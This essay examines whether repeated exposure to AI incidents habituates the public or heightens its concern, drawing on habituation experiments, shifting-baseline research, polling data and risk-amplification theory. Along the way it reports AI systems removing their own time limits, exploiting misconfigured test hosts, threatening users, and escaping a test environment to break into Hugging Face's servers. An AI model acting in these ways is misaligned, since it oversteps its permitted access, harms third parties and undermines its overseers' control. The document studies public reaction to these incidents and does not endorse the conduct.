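# Does repeated exposure to AI make the public less worried? Habituation, shifting baselines and concern about AI risks

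## What habituation and shifting baselines mean, and how they could be detected

Since chatbots first reached a mass audience in late 2022, the public has been exposed to artificial intelligence (AI) in three ways: by using it, through news of its failures, and through news of its achievements. The failures range from chatbots inventing facts to AI systems breaking into outside computer networks. The achievements include a long series of records on tests and in research. How this exposure affects people's worry about AI is an open question, and the three kinds may have different effects.

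If another AI system breaks into a company's network next month, the news may alarm people less than it would have in 2023 because they have heard many similar stories. It may alarm them more because they learned from the earlier stories what to fear. Or it may alarm them less because they have seen several such events pass without lasting harm, which is a good reason to be less alarmed. The terms for telling these cases apart come mostly from the study of animal reflexes, fisheries science and survey research.

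### Habituation and sensitization

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus because the stimulus is repeated, not because the danger has changed. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, by Davis and Egger, gives the example of a cat that turns its head toward the sound of a bell. As the bell rings again and again, the cat turns less often and less far.

Tired muscles or dulled hearing would produce the same decline, so psychologists routinely check whether a different stimulus restores the response. If a mouse runs past the cat and the bell rings again, the cat may turn toward the bell once more, which it could not do if its neck muscles were exhausted. Psychologists call this recovery dishabituation. Electrical recordings also show that the bell still produces as much activity in the first relay of the hearing system as it did at the start, so the change must lie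 deeper in the nervous system.

Steiner and Barry (2014) ran the check on 24 students in *The mechanism of dishabituation*. Each student heard ten identical tones through headphones, about 14 seconds apart, then one tone of a different pitch, then the original tone again. Electrodes on the fingers measured skin conductance, which rises briefly when something catches a person's attention. The response shrank over the ten tones and grew at the new pitch. When the original tone came back, the response was larger than it had been at the tenth tone. The students went through the sequence twice, once with no task and once counting the tones. They responded more strongly when they had to count, but their response still shrank with repetition.

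Sensitization is a stronger response to a stimulus after earlier encounters with it. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that repetition causes both habituation and sensitization, that the two develop independently, and that the visible response is their net result. They supported this dual-process theory with experiments on the startle response of rats and on a leg reflex in cats whose spinal cords were disconnected from the brain. On this theory, a strong stimulus can hide habituation because sensitization strengthens the response while habituation weakens it. A response that stays level over many repetitions may therefore mean that nothing has changed or that two opposite changes have cancelled out.

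Steiner and Barry dispute dual-process theory's claim that dishabituation is a form of sensitization, in which the mouse arouses the cat and the aroused cat reacts more to everything, including the bell. Among the students, the size of the rebound was not reliably linked to the rise in arousal (the correlations were 0.21 and 0.17). A sample of 24 could easily miss a modest link, so the experiment weakens the sensitization explanation but doesn't rule it out. The check still works, because both sides expect a habituated response to return.

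Davis and Egger also reproduce a list of nine features of habituation that Thompson and Spencer drew up in 1966. Several of them suggest what to look for in public reactions to AI:

- The response recovers if the stimulus stops for a while.
- Closely spaced stimuli wear the response down faster.
- Weak stimuli wear it down faster than strong ones, and strong ones may not wear it down at all.
- Habituation to one stimulus spreads to similar ones.
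- The interruption that restores the response (the mouse) loses its power too if it keeps happening.

If alarm at AI news had these features of habituation, frequent reports of small errors would dull it fastest, a year with little such news would restore some of it, and a disaster might not dull it at all. This is only an analogy, because people answering a pollster draw on memory, argument and party loyalty, which they don't need in order to turn toward a bell.

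Animals react more to loud sounds than to soft ones to begin with, so they take longer to reach a low level of response when the sounds are loud. But Davis and Egger report that when experimenters later tested all the animals with the same sound, those that had heard the loud sounds had lost more of their response. The apparent rule that animals habituate more to weak stimuli was therefore partly a result of how they were tested. Studies of public alarm can have the same problem. If they compare the public's reaction to a minor chatbot error in 2023 with its reaction to a serious break-in in 2026, they can't separate a change in people from a difference between the events. A fair test would compare reactions to the same event at both times.

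Habituation is often useful, and does harm only when it dulls the response to a warning. Schmid and colleagues, who edited *Habituation Mechanisms and Their Impact on Cognitive Function*, describe it as a filter that screens out irrelevant stimuli and leaves attention free for important ones.

### Shifting baselines

A shifting baseline is a change in what people treat as normal, which makes a large long-run change look small at each moment. In his 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its career as the natural level and measured losses from there. Stocks fell during that career, so the next generation started from a lower baseline. The profession could therefore lose track of how many fish there had once been, even if every scientist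 remembered their own working life accurately.

Habituation weakens a person's reaction to an event they notice. A shifted baseline instead makes a person underestimate how much has changed, because they measure from the wrong starting point, though they may react normally to the change they do see.

Ecologists distinguish generational amnesia, in which younger people never knew the earlier state, from personal amnesia, in which people forget a change they lived through. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) looked for evidence of both, then scarce, in people's beliefs about the numbers of various birds. According to Anthropocene's summary, *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), perceptions of past bird numbers differed by generation, as Pauly's argument would predict. For two of the three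 most threatened species, the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants had a more accurate sense of the decline and were more likely to support conservation. Only a few participants showed personal amnesia, judging present numbers well but remembering no change.

That last finding makes it harder to explain present attitudes to AI by a shifting baseline. About four years have passed since late 2022, far too few for one generation to replace another. Of today's adults, only those aged about 18 to 21 were children then. If the baseline has already shifted for most adults, it must have shifted within individuals. For example, someone astonished by a fluent chatbot in 2022 might now expect one and have forgotten the astonishment. The bird study found little forgetting of that kind. Its clearer result, the gap between generations, is relevant to people who are children now.

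### Concern, salience and vigilance

"Less worried" can mean a drop in concern, salience or vigilance. Concern is how worried people say they are in surveys. Salience is how much they think about the issue unprompted, compared with other issues. Vigilance is concern that leads people to watch for danger, take precautions or demand action.

American polls from the autumn of 2026 show how much these can differ. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast in a poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organization NORC. The polling company Gallup regularly asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", without offering a list of answers. In the September 2026 results of Gallup's *Most Important Problem*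 series, 1% gave an answer that Gallup filed under "advancement of computers/technology", while 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named the cost of living.

The comparison is rough, partly because thinking that AI is moving too fast is not quite the same as being worried about it. Gallup also has no separate category for AI, and might count a person who fears losing a job to AI under unemployment. But unemployment also drew only 1%, so how Gallup sorts answers cannot account for a gap of this size. Neither figure measures vigilance, since someone among the 64% may check every answer a chatbot gives and write to a legislator about AI, or may do nothing.

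Salience also depends on what else is happening. Gallup (2026) found that mentions of war in the Middle East rose from almost none in February 2026 to 8% in April, while mentions of immigration fell from 20% to 11%. Attention to AI could drop in the same way during a war or a recession, even if nobody had become less worried about it.

### Explanations that resemble habituation

Three other things can look like habituation from outside.

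Worry may fall because people have learned that the danger is small. Someone who has used a chatbot daily for three years and caught its errors in time has evidence about those errors, and may be right to worry less. In pure habituation, worry fades even though the person has learned nothing new about the risk.

People may have given up because they no longer believe they can affect the danger, even though they still think it is serious. They then stop following the subject and stop acting. In a survey, this might show up as low interest or low support for action, which an analyst could mistake for a lack of worry.

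People may also be calm because others are calm. Someone who privately wonders whether to worry sees nobody else reacting and concludes that there is no cause. When everyone does this, a whole population can look relaxed while many of its members are uneasy.

Exposure to AI might change two clusters of judgments that risk researchers call dread and unfamiliarity. Dread covers judgments that a hazard is catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. Unfamiliarity covers judgments that a hazard is new, hard to observe and poorly understood.

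For a series of polls, the explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What happens to concern | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Each similar event raises it less; it recovers after a quiet spell or a new kind of event | People rate the danger as high as before |
| Sensitization | Each event raises it more, or leaves it higher | Mild events now cause reactions that only serious ones used to cause |
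| Shifting baseline | It stays level while AI changes a great deal | People misremember what they once expected of AI, or younger people find the same event more normal |
| Learning that the danger is small | It falls, and stays down until bad evidence arrives | People's estimates of the danger fall too, most of all among those with relevant experience |
| Giving up | It stays high or drifts down | Estimates of the danger stay high, but fewer people think action would help |
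| Staying calm because others are calm | It stays low, then jumps when others show alarm | People underestimate how worried those around them are |

Habituation, learning and giving up would each explain a fall in measured concern about equally well. Level concern could reflect a shifting baseline, or habituation and sensitization balancing each other. Davis and Egger describe the same difficulty in the laboratory, where a single measure of behavior cannot separate two processes that both affect it. To separate these explanations, pollsters would have to ask at least how worried people are, how likely they think serious harm is, and whether they think anyone can prevent it. Asking about the same described event each year would provide the kind of fixed test that the animal experiments needed.

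Pollsters could also use the check with the mouse. If chatbot errors have stopped alarming people, and then something quite different happens, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, a pollster can ask about chatbot errors again. A rebound in concern would suggest habituation. The check is weaker for opinions than for reflexes, though, because a reasonable person might take the attack as evidence that AI in general, including chatbots, is less safe than they had thought, whereas the mouse gave the cat no information about the bell.

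### What polls can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on public concern comes from repeated cross-sections, polls that ask the same question of a fresh sample each time. For example, AP-NORC (2026) has asked whether the country is heading in the right direction dozens of times since 2017, using samples of about 1,000 to 2,600 adults. In both July and September 2026, 26% said "right direction". Those figures would look the same if nobody had changed their mind or if a tenth of the country had switched each way. Researchers could distinguish these cases with a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly.

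The same limit applies to comparisons between two trends. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* found that the share of Americans who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70%, while more people came to believe that AI does more harm than good. Separate samples can't show whether the same people changed in both ways, so these trends don't establish that knowledge made people more suspicious.

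Sampling error also hides small movements. Gallup's July 2026 poll of 1,200 adults had a margin of error of 4 percentage points. The margin for a change between two such polls is the square root of 4² + 4², or about 5.7 points, so a shift of 3 or 4 points in a figure near 50% may be chance. Percentages close to zero have smaller margins but represent very few respondents, since 1% of 1,200 is 12 people.

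Gallup chose its respondents by dialing random telephone numbers. Many online polls instead use opt-in samples, made up of people who volunteered to take surveys. Weighting can match these volunteers to the population by age, sex or education, but they may still feel differently about technology. They may well use AI more than other people do, which is a serious problem when studying the effect of using AI. A change in how a pollster recruits its sample can therefore look like a change in public opinion.

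Question wording can matter more than any of this, and Gallup itself warns that it can bias a poll. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year before. That figure, the 64% who thought AI was developing too fast and the 1% who named technology unprompted all come from within about a month of one another, but they measure different things in partly different populations. A trend in concern is therefore meaningful only when the question, the answer options and the sampling method have stayed the same.

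## The view that each early scare weakens the next

Several writers who think advanced AI could be catastrophic also think people will miss the danger because weaker versions of it will come first. They argue that the first AI systems to lie to users or get around restrictions are too weak to do much harm, so people are right to stay calm. By the time a stronger system does the same thing, people are used to staying calm. If this view is correct, the AI failures the public has seen since 2022 have made people more likely to ignore dangerous ones.

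### Alexander's argument

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander began *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024) with two incidents from that year. The Japanese startup Sakana had built an "AI scientist", a program that generates ideas for improving a piece of software, tests them and writes a paper about the results. When it couldn't finish a paper within the time limit its makers had set, it edited its own code to remove the limit.

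Alexander accepts a more mundane explanation from Jimmy Koppel, who had looked into the case in detail, though the incident sounds like a machine escaping its controls. The coding tool inside the program sends error messages to a language model to get fixes. In this case the error was that the program had run out of time, so the model removed the time limit. Nobody had tried to stop the program from changing its own code.

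The other incident involved o1, an OpenAI model also known as Strawberry. Testers asked it to break into a protected file, but a mistake in the test setup had put the file out of reach. The model found a badly configured part of the test computer that it should not have been able to enter, and used it to create a new test environment containing the file. In Alexander's account, the testers told a hacking program to hack, forgot to exempt their own computer, and had left that computer poorly secured.

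Alexander writes that in 2010 people could easily say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its makers never programmed, and edit its own code to gain power or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done all of these things, and each time there was an innocent explanation. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a New York Times reporter and tried to break up his marriage, its behavior looked like a software bug.

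Alexander finds these explanations reasonable, and that troubles him. He concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it." He imagines a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet, and people leave the problem to security staff, much as they put up with Excel turning entries into dates. He says he can't quite rule this future out, though he doesn't forecast it. He models it on the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it.

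In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that a "warning shot", an incident that reveals a danger without causing a disaster, will look clumsy or even endearing, because by definition nothing bad happened. The main example is Sydney, a persona of the Bing chatbot that threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, so people found it funny, made memes about it and set its words to music, while Microsoft patched the behavior. Whether an event counts as a warning is therefore "a conclusion, not a fact", and the many people who say they will worry about AI once there is a warning shot may not recognize one.

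### The Lemoine effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In an online supplement to the book, *The Lemoine Effect*, they describe a similar process. They name it after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA system was sentient.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the most easily alarmed person is the first to raise each alarm about AI, and does so too early. Other people correctly dismiss the alarm as overblown. Society then learns not to take the issue seriously, which makes it hard for anyone to raise it again, even after the technology has improved. When thousands of people watch the same technology and differ in how much it takes to alarm them, the most easily alarmed person is almost certain to speak first.

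Yudkowsky and Soares don't think LaMDA was conscious, and their best guess is that later systems aren't either. They point out that science fiction had long treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a bright red line, but systems trained to imitate people crossed it early, when the claim meant little. AI companies then discouraged their models from making the claim. In its April 2025 guidelines, for instance, OpenAI told ChatGPT not to make confident claims about its own consciousness or bring the subject up unprompted. Yudkowsky and Soares say the line people cross first in practice is a dull reddish brown, and companies and governments get used to ignoring it as it slowly turns redder.

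The slow change of color describes a shifting baseline, whereas in Lemoine's own story a loud alarm was publicly rebuffed. Either can happen without the other. The 2026 post *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* calls the gradual shift "frog boiling" and applies the term to armed robots. Drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response, and the press covers robot assaults in Ukraine as defense-industry news. This didn't require a false alarm, because each step was only a little larger than the one before.

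### The four premises

Alexander's argument and the Lemoine effect have the same structure:

1. The first cases of a dangerous kind of behavior occur in weak systems and do no serious harm.
2. People who dismiss each of these cases are right.
3. The dismissal attaches to the kind of behavior, not to the weakness of the system.
4. So when a strong system behaves in the same way, people will dismiss that case too, although it is dangerous.

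The first premise fits most of the early cases of deception and escape. Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), though he was writing about AI achievements rather than escapes. People misjudge how hard tasks are, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage tend to be ones that are easier than expected. The first escapes should be easy ones for the same reason, as o1's was.

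The premise fits less well with failures that nobody could reasonably dismiss as harmless. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares mention high-profile cases in which chatbots that flattered and agreed with vulnerable users led to psychosis and suicide.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what people dismissed. They were right that Sakana's program and o1 posed no threat, but the incidents may still have carried information. OpenAI called o1's behavior benign but said it showed key elements of power seeking, because when its goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources and used them in an unexpected way. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that nobody knows whether models in such cases were really reasoning deceptively or acting out the role of a rogue AI. People could safely conclude only that these particular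 systems couldn't do much damage.

Such a narrow conclusion gives people no reason to stay calm about a stronger system, so the argument depends on the third premise, that people move from "this program is too weak to hurt anyone" to "programs do this sort of thing, and it's fine". None of these writers has measured whether people do this.

Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024) explains why the inference would be a mistake. A doctor warns a patient that nobody knows whether 100 mg of an experimental drug is safe. The patient takes it and is fine, and is fine again after the same warning at 250 mg and at 500 mg. These results show only that those three doses were safe, but the patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

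He also works out how much a quiet outcome should change a person's mind, using the fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if the United States sent Ukraine stronger arms. Suppose one theory puts the chance at 2% for each new weapon, another puts it at zero, and a person starts out thinking the two equally likely. After three weapons and no nuclear strike, the probability of the first theory is

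0.98³ / (0.98³ + 1) ≈ 0.485,

which is barely below the 50% it started with. If the first theory had put the chance at 90% each time, the same three outcomes would have cut its probability to about 0.1%. A run of harmless incidents should therefore discredit someone who confidently predicted disaster each time, and hardly affect someone who warned of a small risk that grows as AI improves.

There is some evidence that people make the mistake anyway. Alexander reports that in the debate over SB 1047, an AI safety bill, some people argued that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10²³ computing operations, then about models trained with 10²⁴, and had been wrong both times. He also admits to making the mistake himself. He had heard allegations in 2020 and 2022 that Joe Biden had dementia, thought that Biden's public performances had disproved them, and so gave them little attention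 when they returned in 2024. He estimates that a man of Biden's age has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year, so there was roughly an 8% chance that the answer had changed in the two years since he last considered the question.

These examples show that the third premise can be true of attentive people, but they don't show how often it is. Gwern argues that adults laugh when a small child coldly threatens to kill them because they know children reliably grow up to be moral. But the same adults wouldn't laugh at a grown man who made the threat, however many toddlers they had heard make it. Gwern didn't intend it this way, but the comparison suggests that the premise is limited, because people take strength into account when they can see it. With AI they often can't, since a weak chatbot and a powerful one may look much the same on a screen. The premise is most plausible for people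 who have no other way of telling how capable a system is.

The laboratory findings on habituation don't settle the matter either, because habituation spreads to similar stimuli but not always to strong ones. An experiment on people could test the third premise directly. Researchers would tell half the participants about several harmless incidents, each with an innocent explanation, and tell the other half nothing. Everyone would then read about the same new incident, involving an AI system described to some as weak and to others as very capable. If the premise is true, participants who had read about the harmless incidents should be less alarmed than the others, even when the system is described as very capable.

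The fourth premise holds only if the later case resembles the earlier ones closely enough for people to see it as more of the same. In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news." Eleven months later, OpenAI announced that its models had got out of a test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was the same kind of behavior as o1's, but it affected a real company, and it did make the news. The Associated Press report, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), quoted Soares himself calling it a warning shot.

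Alexander wrote in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) that a well-known OpenAI researcher seemed "spooked". In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), an employee of an AI safety organization described giving up a long-held belief that extreme scenarios were very unlikely. The researcher and the employee presumably both knew of many earlier incidents.

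These reactions, and the wider alarm that followed in the autumn, are evidence against the claim that nothing will ever seem scary once an AI has done it. They don't rule out the milder claim that the earlier incidents weakened the reaction, because nobody can observe how people would have responded without them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that a minor disaster might turn the public against AI, and their advice not to wait for a warning has other support. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy mistake first. Any earlier disaster would come from a weaker system, and AI companies could blame it on terrorists or present it as a reason to build smarter AI. They cite COVID-19, after which governments still didn't ban the riskiest research on viruses. These are reasons to expect a poor response even to the first disaster, whether or not repetition makes people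 less worried.

### From specialists to the public

Most of these writers describe people who follow AI closely. *The Lemoine Effect* describes companies and governments getting used to ignoring the line and researchers being "inoculated against concern", and it mentions the general public only as "society". Alexander says the Sakana story drew attention in his corner of the internet.

The public may not go through the same process. People can't get used to incidents they never heard about. If they saw a headline about an AI that rewrote its own code to escape a limit, but never saw the explanation Koppel used to dismiss it, they may be more worried as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares also think AI developers have reasons to play down troubling evidence, even in their own minds, and most of the public has no such stake.

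Insiders can also learn gradually of events that reach the public suddenly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and started hacking other companies in July, the month OpenAI disclosed it. People at OpenAI could have got used to this step by step. The public heard about a break-in at another company all at once, which should make gradual acceptance less likely.

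Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, applies the view to the public in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* (2025). She imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and causes the deaths of several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and by the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest. When audiences next hear of such an event, she writes, "they will worry less, because they've heard that before."

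Elmore's argument differs from Alexander's. In her story there are deaths, and people overlook the danger because they are confused about the cause, not because someone correctly told them there was nothing to fear. The story is invented, and although she says elsewhere in the essay that the public is now used to chatbots lying, she cites no survey.

Elmore's own counterexample is ChatGPT. She thinks it worked as a warning because almost everyone had believed that computers couldn't talk like that and noticed at once that they had been wrong. She quit her job in another field and founded PauseAI US months later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly says that many people who had not been worried about AI became much more worried after trying GPT-4. On Elmore's account, an event alarms people if they already have some idea of what it would mean, so the same series of incidents could make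 one person less worried and another more worried.

### Other people's calm

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky explained inaction without appealing to repetition. He was responding to people who wanted to delay work on AI safety until a clear sign showed that artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level ability) was close. He argued that no such sign would come, beginning with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley.

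In an experiment by Latané and Darley, students filled out a questionnaire in a room as smoke began to pour in. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke. Only 10% did when they sat with two actors told to appear unconcerned. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

If each student in a group of three had behaved like a student alone, there would have been about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) that at least one of them would respond. Someone responded in only three of the eight groups, or 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

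Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance, the psychologists' term for people staying calm because the others look calm. He thinks the fear of looking foolish holds the students back. The counts alone can't confirm this, because a student who stayed seated may have been embarrassed to react or may have concluded from the others' faces that there was no fire. Either way, the students hadn't been through a series of false alarms beforehand, so people can fail to respond to a danger the first time they meet it.

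A fire alarm solves the students' problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving. Yudkowsky points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. He can't remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. He kept leaving anyway, which doesn't fit the view that each false alarm weakens the next. One reader commented that they normally ignore fire alarms, and another suggested that people obey alarms because schools drill them to. Research on false alarms has tested how much repetition matters.

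Ridicule may make people less concerned, or it may only make them less willing to voice their concern. People who laughed at Lemoine may have convinced onlookers that talk of conscious machines was silly, or taught them to keep such thoughts to themselves. An anonymous survey could help distinguish these effects, since people who are afraid of looking foolish can admit to a pollster what they wouldn't say at work. They could also speak up soon after a few others do, whereas people who have stopped worrying would need new reasons to start again.

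In *AI #185* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, described a "preference cascade" in which people were finally admitting that they thought AI might kill everyone. He said it grew much faster after a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September and issued a public warning. If he is right, many of those people had been worried for some time but had kept quiet.

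## The view that exposure makes people more alert

OpenAI has long argued that weak AI systems prepare people for strong ones, though Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares fear that exposure to weak systems will lead people to ignore strong ones. Research on public reactions to accidents gives another reason to expect alertness, because even a small accident can cause great alarm when people take it as a sign of worse to come.

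### Why OpenAI releases AI gradually

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, "personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems" and put regulation in place. If a very powerful system arrived all at once, people might have only one chance to get it right. With weaker systems, they can work out what they want while mistakes do less harm.

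In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI said that firsthand experience with its tools had drawn people into the debate about AI. It gave no figures, but Carlsmith's remark that many people became worried after trying GPT-4 is consistent with this claim.

OpenAI predicts that people will understand AI better and adapt to it, which could mean worrying less. It doesn't predict that they will worry more. The company's own worry about GPT-2, a model that writes text, is an example. In 2019 it held back the full version for fear that people would use it to deceive or abuse others. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls that fear "a misplaced worry" and says it led the company to discover gradual release. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, disputes this account, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough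 theory*. He argues that OpenAI was already practising gradual release when it released GPT-2 in stages, and that many safety experts welcomed the care given what they knew at the time.

The argument works only if each system is a good guide to the next. OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, but now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If there is a jump, years of experience with chatbots might be a poor guide to what comes next and leave people overconfident. OpenAI acknowledged in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that superintelligence might develop and spread too fast for society to adapt in the usual way. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, propose an international organization that could slow development when society needs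 time to catch up.

People also learn only about the AI they encounter. In the same 2025 statement, OpenAI called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense". Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day learns how often it gets them wrong, but little about systems that can break into computer networks.

Altman wrote of AI in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "after some initial shock, most of us are pretty used to it", and that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He means this as good news, since people who take one advance for granted soon ask for the next. But it also describes a shifting baseline, which supports the opposing view that exposure makes people less worried. Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that people are used to AI only in the sense that they have found ways to mostly ignore it. If he is right, people may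 be learning less from exposure to AI than OpenAI hopes.

People can lose their sense of wonder and stay careful, though. Altman and Pachocki think the wonder of electric light probably wore off fast, but they point out that societies built traffic laws, crash tests and driver's licenses around the car. Institutions can learn this way even when most individuals have stopped thinking about the danger. For example, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company now supported some California AI bills it had not endorsed before, because of the recent jump in capabilities. But a company has its own political reasons for such a change, and the public may not react as OpenAI did.

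### Three Mile Island and signal value

In 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released radioactivity. The release was unlikely to kill anyone, yet few accidents in American history had cost society so much, according to *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988). The accident devastated the company that ran the plant, brought stricter regulation, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and increased opposition to nuclear power. It may even have made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering.

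Kasperson and colleagues explain this by an accident's signal value, which is how far people take it as a sign of worse to come, regardless of the harm it did. A train wreck can kill many people yet disturb few beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people conclude that nobody understands or controls the technology.

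Events can have high signal value even if nobody is hurt. Kasperson and colleagues give these examples:

| Event | What people may conclude |
|---|---|
| Scientists report that certain chemicals are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared |
| Regulators or company officials resign for reasons of conscience | Those in charge are hiding the risks |
| Waste spreads beyond a hazardous waste site | Those in charge have lost control |
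| Scientists disagree about whether a health study is sound | The experts don't understand the hazard |
| Regulators say a contaminant in the water is much less risky than other things | Those in charge don't care about the people it will harm |

Several AI incidents resemble these events. An AI system that gets out of its test environment is a little like waste leaving its site, and the researcher who left Anthropic in September is like an official who resigns over a matter of conscience.

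Signal value also suggests that an incident may damage public confidence even when it has a harmless explanation. In Alexander's account, o1 got in because its testers had been careless. This explanation should calm someone who feared that the model was plotting, but it could alarm someone who had assumed that the testers were competent.

### How alarm grows

Kasperson and colleagues call the wider process the social amplification of risk. They borrow the idea from communications theory, in which a transmitter can strengthen or weaken a signal before passing it on. The process has four main steps:

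1. An event happens, and people experience it directly or hear about it.
2. Scientists, companies, public agencies, news media, campaign groups and friends pass on information about it. Each selects some parts, drops others and adds an interpretation. At Three Mile Island, for example, reports that a bubble of hydrogen could blow the top off the reactor within two days increased fear around the world.
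3. People interpret what they hear. They use mental shortcuts, judge it by their values and compare their impressions with those of people around them. Then they decide whether to tolerate the risk or act against it.
4. Their actions have secondary effects, such as lost sales, new regulations, higher insurance costs or less trust in institutions. People notice these effects too, and the process can start again.

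The effects can reach people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it.

Repetition generally strengthens alarm in this model. Kasperson and colleagues argue that heavy coverage draws attention away from other problems, awakens fears people already had and reminds them of earlier accidents. People are also more likely to believe a claim they have heard several times, especially from different sources. Reassurance may not undo the effect. The physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

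There is some evidence that when one AI misbehaves, people become more suspicious of others like it. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 Americans read a story about an office assistant, described to some as a chatbot and to others as a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that it could blame the damage for its falling behind at work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The misconduct raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

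In a second experiment with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about AIs or humans in general. The AI's misconduct again harmed opinions of all AIs, but the human's misconduct did not harm opinions of all humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. They also describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, in which an AI's mistake in running a welfare program lowered opinions of other AIs more than a human official's mistake lowered opinions of other officials.

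These experiments tested reactions to a single invented failure, not to repeated ones, and Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgments, not worry about danger. The experiments do show that people readily generalize from one AI to all AIs. Alexander's argument assumes that people generalize in a similar way, from one harmless incident to calm about AI in general. If people see AIs as much alike, reassurance might spread as easily as alarm, but the experiments didn't test that.

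*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), a study of online posts, deals more directly with repetition. It describes users pointing one another to what others are saying and listing one harm after another, until the danger seems greater than any single incident would suggest. But people who post about the risks of chatbots are probably more worried than most, and a study of their posts can't show how the wider public reacts.

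### When the same process weakens alarm

Social amplification can also work in reverse, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples include indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all of which worried people less than the evidence warranted. Some attenuation is necessary, because nobody could cope if they reacted fully to every risk they met in a day.

Warnings can accumulate for years without much response. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes research by Cantor and colleagues on the American opioid crisis. Signs of danger increased before 2011, but the public response stayed muted, which allowed the crisis to grow into a national emergency. After 2011, the media paid more attention and people increasingly looked for someone to hold accountable.

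Whether alarm grows or shrinks depends partly on the information. Kasperson and colleagues name four features that matter: how much information there is, whether people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what images it calls to mind, such as mushroom clouds for nuclear power. Disputes among experts tend to make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard, which raises concern if they already fear it. For instance, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) quoted a technology analyst, Brian Jackson, who said the incident did not prove that AI had become an independent intelligence. A comment like this might reassure some readers and convince others that experts can't agree on what happened.

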